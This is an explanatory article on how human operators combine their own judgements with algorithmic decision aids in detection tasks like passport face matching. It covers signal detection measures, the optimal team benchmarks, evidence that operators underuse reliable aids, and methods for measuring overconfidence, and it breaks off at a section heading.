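# Overconfidence in One's Own Perception and the Accuracy of Algorithm-Assisted Detection

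## Detection tasks, decision aids and overconfidence

In algorithm-assisted detection, a person (the operator) decides whether a target is present in an image, a scan or a pair of faces, with help from a computer program (the aid) that displays its own verdict on the same case. At passport control, for example, an officer compares a traveller with the passport photograph, while software that has made the same comparison displays "same" or "different". The operator can accept the aid's verdict or overrule it. Team accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct.

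Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, describe officers who monitor electronic airport gates through a computer interface, which shows how closely each face fits its passport photograph and flags possible mismatches. The officers' job is to catch cases where the system admits an impostor or turns away the rightful holder. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* gives two reasons for keeping a person in this role: people can recognise when automated matching is not appropriate, and someone has to handle the cases where the technology fails.

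A person working with an algorithm often does worse than the better of the two would alone. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people judged 78 pairs of unfamiliar faces, each visible for between two and ten seconds. Participants first answered alone, then saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system, then gave a final answer. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system would be right on 92.3% of pairs. Participants' accuracy rose from 65.3% alone to 78.9% with the aid, but they would have scored 92.3% if they had copied all its answers.

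These participants were members of the public recruited online, but professional experience alone does not guarantee better performance. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, passport officers who checked an average of 60 lists of candidate faces a day did no better on such lists than untrained students.

A common explanation is that operators overrate their own perception and so overrule the aid when it is right. Testing this explanation requires distinguishing how well operators see from how readily they raise an alarm, and what they believe from what they do.

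### Hits, misses, sensitivity and criterion

Suppose the target is an impostor. The officer's decision then has four possible outcomes.

| | Officer decides "different" | Officer decides "same" |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller is an impostor | Hit | Miss |
| Traveller is the rightful holder | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The choice of target is a convention, so anyone comparing studies has to check which target each one uses. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, count a correct "same" as a hit. They note that other researchers count a correct "different" instead, which reverses the sign of the criterion measure described below.

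The hit rate (the share of impostors who are caught) and the false-alarm rate (the share of rightful holders who are wrongly stopped) summarise the table. Signal detection theory, the standard account of decisions on noisy evidence, explains how the two rates move together. In every comparison, the officer gets some impression of difference between the faces. This impression is stronger on average for impostors, but the ranges for impostors and rightful holders overlap, because some impostors look very like the photograph and some rightful holders have changed a good deal since it was taken. The officer therefore has to set a criterion, which is how strong the impression must be before they say "different". A lower criterion catches more impostors but also stops more honest travellers. The hit rate can rise while the false-alarm rate falls only if the two ranges overlap less. Sensitivity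 measures this separation, or how well an observer tells targets from non-targets regardless of any leaning towards yes or no.

The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means that the observer cannot tell targets from non-targets at all. For the criterion, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2. Zero is neutral, and a negative value marks a leaning towards "target present". Some authors leave out the minus sign.

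*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives an example about memory for faces that can be adapted to two imaginary officers. Officer A stops 84% of impostors and 16% of rightful holders. Officer B stops 98% of impostors and 50% of rightful holders. With equal numbers of each kind of traveller, A is right 84% of the time and B only 74%, even though they distinguish impostors from rightful holders equally well. Their d′ is about 2.0 in both cases (0.99 + 0.99 for A and 2.05 − 0 for B). B is right less often because B requires much less evidence before stopping someone (c is about −1, against 0 for A).

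The percentage correct also depends on how common targets are, so a team's accuracy means little without that figure. Mueller and colleagues made 10% of their face pairs impostors, to better match real checkpoints. At that rate, A would still be right 84% of the time and B would drop to 55%, while an officer who approved everyone would be right 90% of the time.

The aid also has a d′, so its performance can be compared directly with a person's. In each block of the experiment by Hua and colleagues, the aid made one error on 13 same-person pairs and one on 13 different-person pairs, which gives a d′ of about 2.85.

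Stanislaw and Todorov note that d′ is independent of the criterion only if the evidence is normally distributed for both targets and non-targets, with the same spread in each. Researchers cannot check this from plain yes/no answers, but they can from graded ones, such as "definitely different" or "probably different". Because z has no finite value for a rate of 0 or 1, researchers adjust such rates slightly inwards, and with few targets this adjustment can affect the result.

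Distinguishing sensitivity from criterion helps in choosing a remedy when detection gets worse. For example, quality-control inspectors often detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov note that the cause is usually a change in the inspectors' criterion, so the remedies that work would fail if sensitivity had declined instead.

### Disuse and misuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley reviewed how people use automation and defined the terms researchers still apply when people use an aid badly. Misuse, or overreliance, means that the operator gives the aid's advice more weight than its reliability (how often its verdict is correct) warrants. Disuse means giving the advice less weight than the aid's reliability warrants.

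Misuse and disuse both concern how much weight an operator gives an aid, so a single error cannot establish either. An operator who sensibly follows a good aid will share its occasional mistakes. In the study by Hua and colleagues, participants on balance showed disuse. The published totals imply that they overruled a correct verdict more than 1,300 times in about 10,000 final answers, while they had fewer than 800 chances to accept a wrong one. They were right 65% of the time alone and the aid was right 92% of the time, so they would have gained by following it more. Their accuracy did fall on the six pairs that the aid got wrong, because they abandoned correct answers to side with it, and that result resembles misuse when looked at alone.

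Misuse is easiest to see when the advice is worthless. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people a perpetrator's face beside three candidates and attached confidence scores to the candidates at random. The scores carried no information, so participants should have ignored them, but they rated the candidate with the high score as looking most like the perpetrator.

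The experiments by Fysh and Bindemann are harder to classify. They put "same", "different" or "unresolved" labels beside pairs of faces and, in the first experiment, told observers to ignore them. Accuracy on same-person pairs was 81% with a correct label and 72% with a wrong one, so the labels influenced people who had been told to ignore them. But three in four of the "same" and "different" labels were correct, which made them about as accurate as observers were on unresolved pairs (76% when the faces matched, 63% when they did not). A person free to use the labels would therefore have been right to give them some weight.

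### Three kinds of overconfidence

Disuse is a behaviour, whereas overconfidence is an operator's belief that their own judgements are more accurate than they are. Either can occur without the other. The term "overconfidence" also covers several different beliefs.

An operator may overestimate their own score, expecting 80% and getting 65%. They may wrongly believe that they perform better than their colleagues or the aid. They may also be too certain of individual judgements, such as feeling sure whether two faces match when people who feel that sure about the pair are often wrong.

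A group of people can underestimate their accuracy on average while some of them still rate themselves above a highly accurate decision aid. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, asked 160 participants to estimate their score after an unaided face matching test. The average guess was 64% and the average score was 82%. Even so, 25 of them said they were better at the task than an aid they knew to be 95% accurate, although their unaided scores did not differ significantly from everyone else's.

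Confidence in single judgements is well calibrated when it matches the share of answers that are correct. When participants in the study by Hua and colleagues answered "definitely" without help, they were right 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.1% when they said they were guessing, so their confidence was somewhat informative. On any ordinary reading, "definitely" means more than a three-in-four chance of being right, which suggests overconfidence, but its exact size can't be calculated from a scale that uses words.

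Of the three beliefs, only thinking oneself better than the aid gives a person reason to overrule it whenever the two disagree. Overrating one's own score need not do harm, because someone who expects to score 80% but really scores 65% still has every reason to follow an aid that is 92% accurate. Thinking oneself better than one's colleagues has no bearing on whether to follow the aid.

Excessive certainty could do harm even in people who don't overestimate their average accuracy, because they decide whether to overrule the aid one case at a time. In the study by Hua and colleagues, when participants had answered "definitely" and the aid disagreed, the aid was right at least four times in five. But participants who were definite and wrong switched to the aid's correct verdict only 24% to 31% of the time, compared with 64% to 73% for those whose wrong answer was a guess. (These figures are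 calculated from the published counts, which are not detailed enough to give exact values.) This is a correlation. The pairs that produced confident errors may have been unusually misleading to the eye, which could have made people keep their answers whatever they thought of their own ability.

### Trust against self-confidence

The best-known hypothesis linking such beliefs to behaviour is that operators follow the aid when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and otherwise rely on themselves. Trust here means the operator's belief in the aid's ability, and self-confidence means the operator's belief in their own unaided ability, accurate or not. The usual source is a 1994 paper by John Lee and Neville Moray, which followed Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992).

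Their measure is equally simple, and Carragher and colleagues still use it. Participants rate their trust in the aid and their confidence in their own ability, both from 0 to 10, and the researcher subtracts self-confidence from trust. In Carragher and colleagues' study, trust averaged 7.5 and self-confidence 5.9. A positive difference like this one predicts that the operator will tend to rely on the aid.

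Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, describe the research supporting this idea, which used a simulated pasteurization plant rather than a detection task. Participants could run the process by hand or leave it to automation. Those with more confidence in themselves than in the automation tended to take manual control. They turned to the automation when they could no longer manage by hand, for instance during faults, even if it was not very reliable.

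Running a plant differs from checking passports in ways that bear on the hypothesis. A plant operator chooses between manual and automatic control of a continuing process and can watch the results. An officer at a checkpoint makes a new decision about every traveller, may already have formed an impression when the algorithm's verdict appears, and may never find out which was right. The officer can also combine a doubtful impression with a doubtful verdict instead of choosing between them. Balfe and colleagues similarly note that laboratory studies typically treat automation as either on or off. The railway signallers they observed rarely switched off their automatic route-setting system, but they often intervened briefly to force or block a particular decision.

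For detection tasks, it is also unclear whether the comparison should use operators' general confidence in their own eyesight or their certainty about the face in front of them. An operator who generally trusts the aid more than themselves might still rely on their own judgment for a pair that feels obvious. A questionnaire given before the task would miss this because it measures only general confidence.

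In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) explain that the hypothesis implies two possible causes of disuse in detection tasks. Operators may rely too little on a good aid because they are overconfident, trust the aid too little, or both. An operator who overrates their own perception and one who underrates the aid can overrule the aid equally often, so researchers cannot tell from a count of overruled verdicts which belief needs correcting. Tests of the hypothesis in detection tasks have given mixed results.

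## Calculating what the team could achieve and measuring how far it falls short

Judging whether operators overrule the aid too often requires knowing how often they should. An operator who copied every verdict would only match the aid's accuracy, but combining the verdict with their own impression of the case can be more accurate than either alone. The benchmark is the accuracy of a team that combines the two in the best possible way. Calculating it requires only the operator's unaided sensitivity and the aid's hit and false-alarm rates.

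### The contingent-criterion model

In 1985 Robinson and Sorkin proposed what has become the usual model of a person working with a yes/no aid. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes a process in which the aid gives its verdict first and the operator then judges the case with a "contingent" criterion, one that depends on that verdict. A target is more likely after a "target" verdict, so the operator should demand less evidence before reporting one, and more after a "no target" verdict.

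*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to an experiment described below, gives the formula for how much more or less. Let p be the probability that a target is present, given the aid's verdict. If misses and false alarms are equally costly, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where d′ is the operator's own sensitivity and c is the distance from a neutral criterion in standard deviations. When targets and non-targets are equally common and the aid errs equally often on both, p equals the aid's reliability, r, after "target" and 1 − r after "no target". The operator should then lower the criterion after "target", and raise it after "no target", by

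shift = ln[r/(1 − r)] / d′

The ideal shift in an operator's response criterion increases with the aid's reliability and decreases with the operator's own sensitivity (d′), so an operator who overrated their d′ would shift too little.

For example, an operator with a d′ of 1.8 is right 82% of the time alone. If the aid is right 90% of the time, the operator should shift their criterion by ln(9)/1.8, or 1.22, in response to its verdict. On this scale, the operator's impression averages −0.9 for non-targets and +0.9 for targets. When the aid's verdict is "target", the operator should therefore answer "target" unless their impression falls below −1.22, which is weaker than the average impression from a non-target.

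Over 1,000 cases, the aid is right on 900 and wrong on 100. An operator who shifts by 1.22 overrules about 15 of the correct verdicts and 37 of the wrong ones. The team is therefore right on 900 − 15 + 37 = 922 cases, so the benchmark is about 92%. Working alone, the same operator would have disagreed with the aid on nearly 250 cases. The operator does best to accept the aid's verdict in about four out of five of those, and to overrule it only when the evidence against it is strong.

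Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, offer a shortcut. They computed the best possible team d′ for many combinations of operator and aid and found a simple formula that fits the results closely:

team d′ ≈ √(d′operator² + d′aid² − 0.3 × d′operator × d′aid)

The aid in the example has a d′ of 2.56, so the formula gives a d′ of √(3.24 + 6.57 − 1.38), or 2.90, which means 92.7% correct with a neutral criterion. The full calculation gives a d′ of 2.84 and 92.2% correct. The formula gives slightly higher values partly because it assumes the designer has also set the aid's criterion to suit the team. The difference is too small to matter for most planning.

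If the aid shared its full evidence instead of only a yes or no, the formula for the best team d′ would not include the term that contains 0.3. In the example, the team's best d′ would then be 3.13, or about 94% correct.

Combining a person and an aid helps most when the two are about equally sensitive. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that an operator and an aid that each have a sensitivity (d′) of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. If the aid's d′ is 2 and the operator's is still 1, they can reach only 2.06 together, so the operator adds almost nothing to accuracy.

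#### When targets are rare or errors differ in cost

At most checkpoints, impostors are much rarer than rightful holders. Suppose that 10% of travellers are impostors, as in the face pairs of Mueller and colleagues, and that the officer and the aid perform as in the worked example. Half of the aid's "different" verdicts are now false alarms, because it flags 90% of impostors but also 10% of the far more numerous rightful holders. After "different", p is 0.5 and the officer should use a neutral criterion. After "same", p is only about 0.01 and the criterion should be 2.44. The benchmark rises to about 96%, against 90% for the aid and 92% for an officer working alone with the best criterion for that mix of travellers.

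The two criteria are 2.44 apart in both examples. Meyer and Kuchar point out that the right distance between them depends on how well the aid distinguishes targets from non-targets, not on how common targets are or how serious each error is. For a given aid, a more sensitive operator needs a smaller distance, measured in standard deviations. The relative seriousness of the errors shifts both criteria together. If missing an impostor is worse than delaying an honest traveller, the officer should require less evidence of an impostor, whichever verdict the aid gives. The policy that minimises expected harm may then have a lower percentage correct than the benchmark, so an organisation that cares more about misses should not judge its team by accuracy alone.

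#### Shared errors

All these figures assume that the operator performs equally well on the cases the aid gets right and the cases it gets wrong. A team improves on its aid only by correcting the aid's errors, and an operator cannot correct an error they would have made themselves. Suppose the operator in the first example still scores 82% overall but can only guess on the cases the aid gets wrong. The best possible team accuracy then falls from 92.2% to 90.2%, barely above the aid's accuracy alone.

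Some pairs of faces are difficult for both people and face recognition software. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) compared a real algorithm's similarity scores with the accuracy of 383 people on the same 168 pairs. When both photographs showed the same person, people were more accurate on pairs with higher similarity scores (a correlation of 0.56). When the photographs showed different people, they were less accurate on pairs with higher scores, but the correlation was weaker (−0.27). A benchmark that assumes people and the algorithm make errors independently is therefore probably somewhat too high for this task, especially for same-person pairs. Still, some pairs close to the algorithm's threshold were easy for more than 90% of people, so people could have caught some of its likely errors.

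### Operators shift their criterion in the right direction but too little

Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments to see how close people come to the benchmark. Participants judged whether an image of random blue and orange dots contained more orange or more blue. The true split was about 52 to 48. The aid had a d′ of 3 and was right 93% of the time, and the researchers told participants this. After 100 practice trials, each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid, and learned after every trial whether they had been right. The analysis covered 36 people in each experiment. In two experiments the aid also displayed a number for the strength of its evidence, and in one of those two experiments, participants gained or lost points for each answer.

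If orange is counted as the target, the aid raised participants' hit rate in the first experiment from 82% to 90% and lowered their false-alarm rate from 14% to 10%. The other two experiments gave nearly the same figures. Accuracy therefore rose from about 84% to about 90%, but the aid alone was 93% accurate, and the benchmark for an operator of these participants' average ability was about 95%.

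Bartlett and McCarley compared participants' aided d′ with the predictions of seven models to find out what kind of combination would produce such a result. The last column gives the difference between aided d′ and each model's prediction across all three experiments.

| Model | How the team decides | Participants' d′ compared with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Average the operator's evidence with the aid's, giving more weight to the better source | 1.00 lower |
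| Uniform weighting | Average the two with equal weights | 0.92 lower |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Shift the operator's criterion by the right amount | 0.69 lower |
| No/no | Answer "no" only if both say "no" | 0.46 lower |
| Best decides | Let whichever has the higher d′ decide every case | 0.29 lower |
| Probability matching | In a disagreement, side with the aid 93% of the time, at random | 0.11 lower |
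| Coin flip | In a disagreement, choose at random | 0.27 higher |

The first two models need the aid's graded evidence, so participants who didn't see it could not have matched them. But those shown the graded evidence did no better than those shown only "orange" or "blue". Bartlett and McCarley's later *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* varied how an aid displayed its verdicts and again found that people used the aid poorly.

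Probability matching came closest to participants' overall sensitivity, and the small remaining difference may be due to chance. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers could use it to roughly forecast aided performance. But probability matching did not describe how participants made their decisions. Someone who sides with the aid 93% of the time, regardless of what they see, will lean very strongly towards whichever answer the aid has given, and participants leaned far less than that.

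Participants also shifted their criterion only about half as far as they should have after each verdict, though in the right direction. By the contingent-criterion formula, the best criteria were −1.19 after "orange" and +1.19 after "blue", while participants' estimated criteria were −0.54 and +0.60.

Earlier experiments found the same thing. Meyer and Kuchar describe one from 1974 in which people listened for a faint sound while a visual cue signalled that it was probably there. Listeners used different criteria with and without the cue, but the difference was usually too small. Psychologists call this pattern "sluggish beta" (beta is another measure of the criterion). People without an aid also adjust too little when targets become rarer or when one kind of error has worse consequences. Too small a shift therefore doesn't by itself show that someone distrusts the aid or overrates their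 own perception.

Meyer and Kuchar conclude that people tend to give useless aids too much weight and good aids too little. They cite experiments in which participants kept responding to a warning light that had no relation to the true state of the system.

A contingent criterion, even a badly chosen one, may not be the whole explanation. A second account, in which participants gave in to the aid on some fraction of disagreements regardless of what they saw, fitted the 2017 data almost as well. The difference matters for overconfidence because operators who shift a criterion will overrule the aid mostly when their own impression is strong, whereas the strength of their impression makes no difference if they give in at random. Bartlett and McCarley preferred the first account because the second fitted best only if people's rates of giving in were spread evenly from never to always.

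Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, tested the two accounts again with a task in which people judged numerical readings that were easier or harder to tell apart. In the best-fitting model, people adjusted their criterion on some trials and deferred to the aid outright on others. They conclude that operators are inefficient in more than one way. A remedy that corrects the size of the criterion shift might therefore leave part of the shortfall.

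### The shortfall grows as the aid improves

An operator who shifts their criterion too little loses hardly any accuracy with a poor aid but a good deal with an excellent one. The following figures apply the contingent-criterion model to an operator who is right 82% of the time alone, with equal numbers of targets and non-targets.

| Aid's reliability | Best shift | Team accuracy if the operator ignores the aid | Team accuracy with half the best shift | Benchmark |
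|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.23 | 81.6% | 82.0% | 82.2% |
| 85% | 0.96 | 81.6% | 87.8% | 89.5% |
| 90% | 1.22 | 81.6% | 90.2% | 92.2% |
| 96% | 1.77 | 81.6% | 94.4% | 96.4% |

With a 60% aid, ignoring the verdict altogether costs about half a percentage point. With a 96% aid it costs nearly 15.

Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. The two better aids improved people's performance and the 60% aid did not. Compared with what was possible, people did best with the 60% aid, performing close to the optimum, and became very inefficient as reliability rose. They had not become worse at using aids as the aids got better. Their habit of giving an aid little weight did little harm at 60% because that is nearly the right policy when an aid is close to guessing.

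Task difficulty should matter for a similar reason. A harder task lowers the operator's d′, and dividing by a smaller d′ gives a larger shift. For an operator who is right only 69% of the time alone, the best shift with an aid that is right 90% of the time is 2.2, so the operator should very rarely overrule the aid.

*Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports a test of both predictions with 127 people. Different groups worked with aids of different reliability and on tasks of different difficulty. Every group fell short of the optimum, and the loss in accuracy was substantial. The gap was widest with the most reliable aid and with the hardest task, because people failed to rely more on the aid when it was more reliable or when they needed it more.

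An organisation that replaces an 85% aid with a 96% one should therefore expect less improvement than the change in reliability suggests, unless operators also change how much weight they give the aid. In the table, the benchmark and team accuracy with half the best shift both rise by about 7 percentage points between those two aids, but team accuracy rises that much because the operator still shifts half as far as they should with the new aid. An operator who kept using half the best shift for the old aid (0.48) would reach only about 91% with the new one.

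McCarley (2020) found that people working with an aid whose d′ was 3 combined its judgments with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs. Difficulty combining two opinions therefore does not fully explain why people have difficulty using an aid.

### The same shortfall in face matching

Carragher and Hancock found an even larger shortfall in face matching, a task closer to checking a passport than judging coloured dots is. In their Experiment 1a, members of the public matched 84 pairs of unfamiliar faces alone, then another 84 with or without seeing the decisions of a simulated face recognition system. The faces stayed on the screen until the person answered. The system was right on 82 of the 84 pairs (97.6%), and its two errors were on pairs that a real algorithm had scored close to its threshold. The researchers told participants how accurate the simulated system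 was and asked them to correct it when they thought it was wrong.

The 53 people who saw the verdicts improved from 75.5% to 83.5% accuracy. A control group of 46, who saw only that the system was offline, stayed at 75%, so practice does not explain the gain. In Experiment 1b, which added a similarity score to each verdict, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.6%, but the difference between the two experiments was not statistically significant. In two further experiments in the series, the aid was 92.9% accurate, and people were also less accurate than the aid.

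In Experiment 1a, the average participant using the aid got about 14 of 84 answers wrong. The aid made so few mistakes that at most two of these errors could have come from accepting a wrong verdict, so at least 12 came from overruling a correct one. In Experiment 1b, at least nine of the average participant's errors came from overruling a correct verdict.

People who were better at matching faces on their own did not gain significantly more or less from the aid. Under the best policy, weaker participants would have gained much more than stronger ones, because the aid was so reliable that everyone would have reached nearly the same high score.

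Participants scored below the aid even when its errors were easy to catch. In a later experiment, Carragher and Hancock used a 90.5% accurate aid, one version of which erred only on pairs that more than 89% of people had judged correctly without help. A good operator could have caught most of these errors, but participants often missed them and also overruled many of the aid's correct verdicts.

### Against the person, the aid or the benchmark

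Studies of such teams often report a single comparison, and the same result can look like a success or a failure depending on which comparison is chosen. The benchmarks below are approximate because they come from applying the contingent-criterion model to each group's average performance and assume independent errors.

| | Person alone | Team | Aid alone | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | 65% | 79% | 92% | 92% |
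| Bartlett and McCarley (2017) | 84% | 90% | 93% | 95% |
| Carragher and Hancock, Experiment 1a | 75% | 83% | 98% | 98% |
| Carragher and Hancock, Experiment 1b | 76% | 87% | 98% | 98% |

In all four rows, the team is more accurate than the person alone, so the aid is worth having, but less accurate than the aid alone, so the person lowers accuracy. Only the benchmark shows how well the operator combines the two sources, because a team can outscore both its members and still use the aid badly. In the earlier table, for example, the operator who shifts half as far as they should with an 85% aid scores 87.8%, which beats both the aid and the operator alone but falls short of the possible 89.5%.

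With a 96% accurate aid, the same half-sized shift leaves the team less accurate than the aid alone. Whether a team beats its better member therefore depends on how evenly matched the two are, as well as on how well the operator uses the advice. When the aid is as good as the one in Experiments 1a and 1b, the benchmark is only about a tenth of a percentage point above the aid's accuracy, so it would be hard to show experimentally that operators improve on the aid, though easy to show that they make the results worse.

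The wider research on people working with AI shows similarly mixed results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports differences in standard deviations so that experiments with different scores can be compared. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two did better alone. This loss was 0.27 on tasks that, like detection, required a choice between fixed options.

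The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was stronger. When the AI alone beat the person alone, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. When the person was stronger, the combination beat both by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same setup for several tasks. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. On bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%.

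Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That may be true, but at least part of the difference may have a simpler explanation, which is that some teams have less to gain from combining their judgments. Someone who scores 55% on fake reviews has almost nothing to add to an aid that scores 73%, so overruling it more than very rarely will lower the score. When the person and the aid are more evenly matched, there is more to gain, and even a clumsy combination can do better than either alone. The meta-analysis did not calculate a benchmark for what the team could achieve in each experiment, so it cannot show which explanation accounts for more of the pattern.

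Newer studies of generative AI show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and pool 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 results because most of the experiments didn't measure the AI alone. The study also excluded simple predictive models and simulated aids, so it doesn't cover experiments like those on dots and faces. Results varied widely between experiments in both reviews, so neither average predicts how a particular team will perform.

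These averages may also partly reflect how researchers run their experiments. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. The typical study had 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right, so participants had little chance to learn how good they or the AI were. The few studies with feedback had somewhat better results, though the evidence was weak. Lack of feedback cannot explain the whole shortfall, since Bartlett and McCarley's participants learned the right answer after every trial and still shifted only about half as far as they should have.

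### Measuring a working team

Applying these comparisons to a real team requires test cases with known answers, and scores on those cases for the operators alone, the aid alone and the two together. Operators should work on different but equally difficult cases with and without the aid. Half of them should start with the aid, or a control group should work without it throughout, as in Carragher and Hancock's experiments, so that improvement from practice is not mistaken for a benefit of the aid. The mix of targets and non-targets should match the real job.

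Measuring the criterion separately after each verdict shows whether operators shift it too little or too much, but it requires many cases that the aid gets wrong. For instance, calculating the false-alarm rate after the verdict "target" requires non-targets that the aid has called targets. In Experiments 1a and 1b, each participant saw only one wrong verdict of each kind, far too few to estimate an individual's criteria. An aid that is right 93% of the time makes about seven errors in 100 cases, and Bartlett and McCarley used a statistical model that pools information across participants. A practical test of a very reliable aid may therefore have to estimate the shift for a whole group of operators.

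The calculation also assumes that operators see equally well with and without the aid. Meyer and Kuchar mention an experiment suggesting that people may look more carefully after an alert. Other people might look less carefully because the aid has already given an answer. In either case, the unaided d′ would no longer describe the operator's contribution to the team.

Finally, the benchmark measures accuracy but not time or effort. Meyer and Kuchar note that an aid that adds little accuracy may still be worth having if it makes the work easier, and that one that adds to the workload may not be. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, measured speed directly in a task of telling circles from ellipses. Correct advice generally did not change people's processing efficiency, and people answered more slowly with an aid that was right only half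 the time than with no aid.

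## Measuring whether operators overrate their own perception

Researchers need a separate test to find out whether operators overrate their perception, because a team's shortfall does not show this. In the test, operators work without the aid and say how accurate they think they are.

The test needs cases with known answers that are about as difficult as those operators face on the job. After each case, the operator states the probability that their answer is right, from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certain). At the end, they estimate how many answers they got right in total. The tester compares the stated probabilities and the estimated total with the actual score. It helps to use equal numbers of targets and non-targets and to tell operators so, because an officer who knows that most travellers are honest can be justifiably confident in every "same" answer without looking at the faces.

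### A ten-case example

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe judge the same ten pairs of faces and get the same six right. Their confidence ratings differ.

| Pair | Answer | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 90% | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | Right | 90% | 60% | 100% |
| 3 | Right | 90% | 60% | 100% |
| 4 | Wrong | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| 5 | Right | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| 6 | Right | 80% | 60% | 100% |
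| 7 | Wrong | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| 8 | Wrong | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| 9 | Right | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| 10 | Wrong | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Average | 60% right | 80% | 60% | 92% |

The simplest measure of overconfidence, which Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, define along with several others, is

overconfidence = average confidence − share of answers that are right

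This gives +20 percentage points for Ana, 0 for Ben and +32 for Chloe. A negative result would mean underconfidence.

Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in an average, so researchers also draw a calibration curve. They group the answers by stated confidence and plot the share of correct answers in each group. Ana was right on 75% of the pairs she rated 90%, 50% of those she rated 80%, and 50% of those she rated 60%. Each share is below her stated confidence, so she is overconfident at all three levels.

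Ben is perfectly calibrated, but his ratings don't distinguish his right answers from his wrong ones. Chloe's ratings separate the two perfectly, although she is the most overconfident of the three. Psychologists use the term resolution for how well ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. One common index is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no resolution and 1 means perfect resolution. Ben scores 0.5, Ana about 0.63 and Chloe 1.

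Resolution matters a good deal when operators are given an aid. Suppose the aid is right 85% of the time on both targets and non-targets, and its errors are independent of the operators' errors. An operator should then overrule it only when their own answer is more than 85% likely to be right. If all three operators treat their own ratings as accurate, Ben never overrules the aid, which is right for someone who can't tell when he is wrong. Chloe overrules it only on pairs where she is right. Ana overrules it whenever it disagrees with one of her 90% answers, and the aid would be right in about two out of three of those disagreements. So average overconfidence alone doesn't predict how much harm an operator will do by overruling an aid.

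Ten cases are too few to judge an operator's accuracy. An operator whose true accuracy was 80% would get six or fewer right out of ten about 12% of the time, so Ana may have been unlucky. Even with 100 cases, the margin of error around a score of 60% is about 10 percentage points in either direction.

### Paying for accurate ratings

People lose nothing by exaggerating their confidence on an ordinary questionnaire. *Fooled twice* (Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which people overrated their ability to tell AI-written text from human writing. Their overconfidence disappeared when they could earn money by estimating their ability accurately.

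The payment has to reward operators for reporting their confidence honestly. If they gain points in proportion to their stated confidence when they are right and lose as many when they are wrong, someone who is 70% sure does best on average by saying 100%. Hainguerlot, Gajdos and colleagues used a matching-probability payment instead in *How overconfidence bias influences suboptimality in perceptual decision making*.

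1. The participant answers and states their confidence.
2. The computer draws a number between 0% and 100% at random.
3. If the number is higher than the stated confidence, the participant gets a lottery ticket with that chance of winning.
4. Otherwise, the participant wins if their answer was right.

Suppose someone has a 70% chance of being right but says 90%. If the computer draws 80%, they keep their own answer and miss a ticket with a better chance. If they say 55% and the computer draws 60%, they swap a 70% chance for a 60% one. They get the better option on every draw only if they say 70%.

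But the penalty for small exaggerations is slight. Saying 90% instead of 70% lowers this person's overall chance of winning only from 74.5% to 72.5%. Participants are unlikely to discover the rule from their winnings, so they have to understand it beforehand. Hainguerlot and colleagues gave their 69 participants instructions, examples and 40 practice trials with feedback before the 512 trials that counted. The participants, who judged which of two circles contained more dots, were still overconfident on average.

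Researchers can also reward people for accurately estimating their total score, but announcing the reward in advance could change how they do the task. Köbis and colleagues paid people for estimating their score on 16 videos to within one, and mentioned this payment only after the last video. If participants had known earlier, they could have flipped a coin for every video and estimated eight, the expected score.

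### Overconfidence depends on how hard the task is

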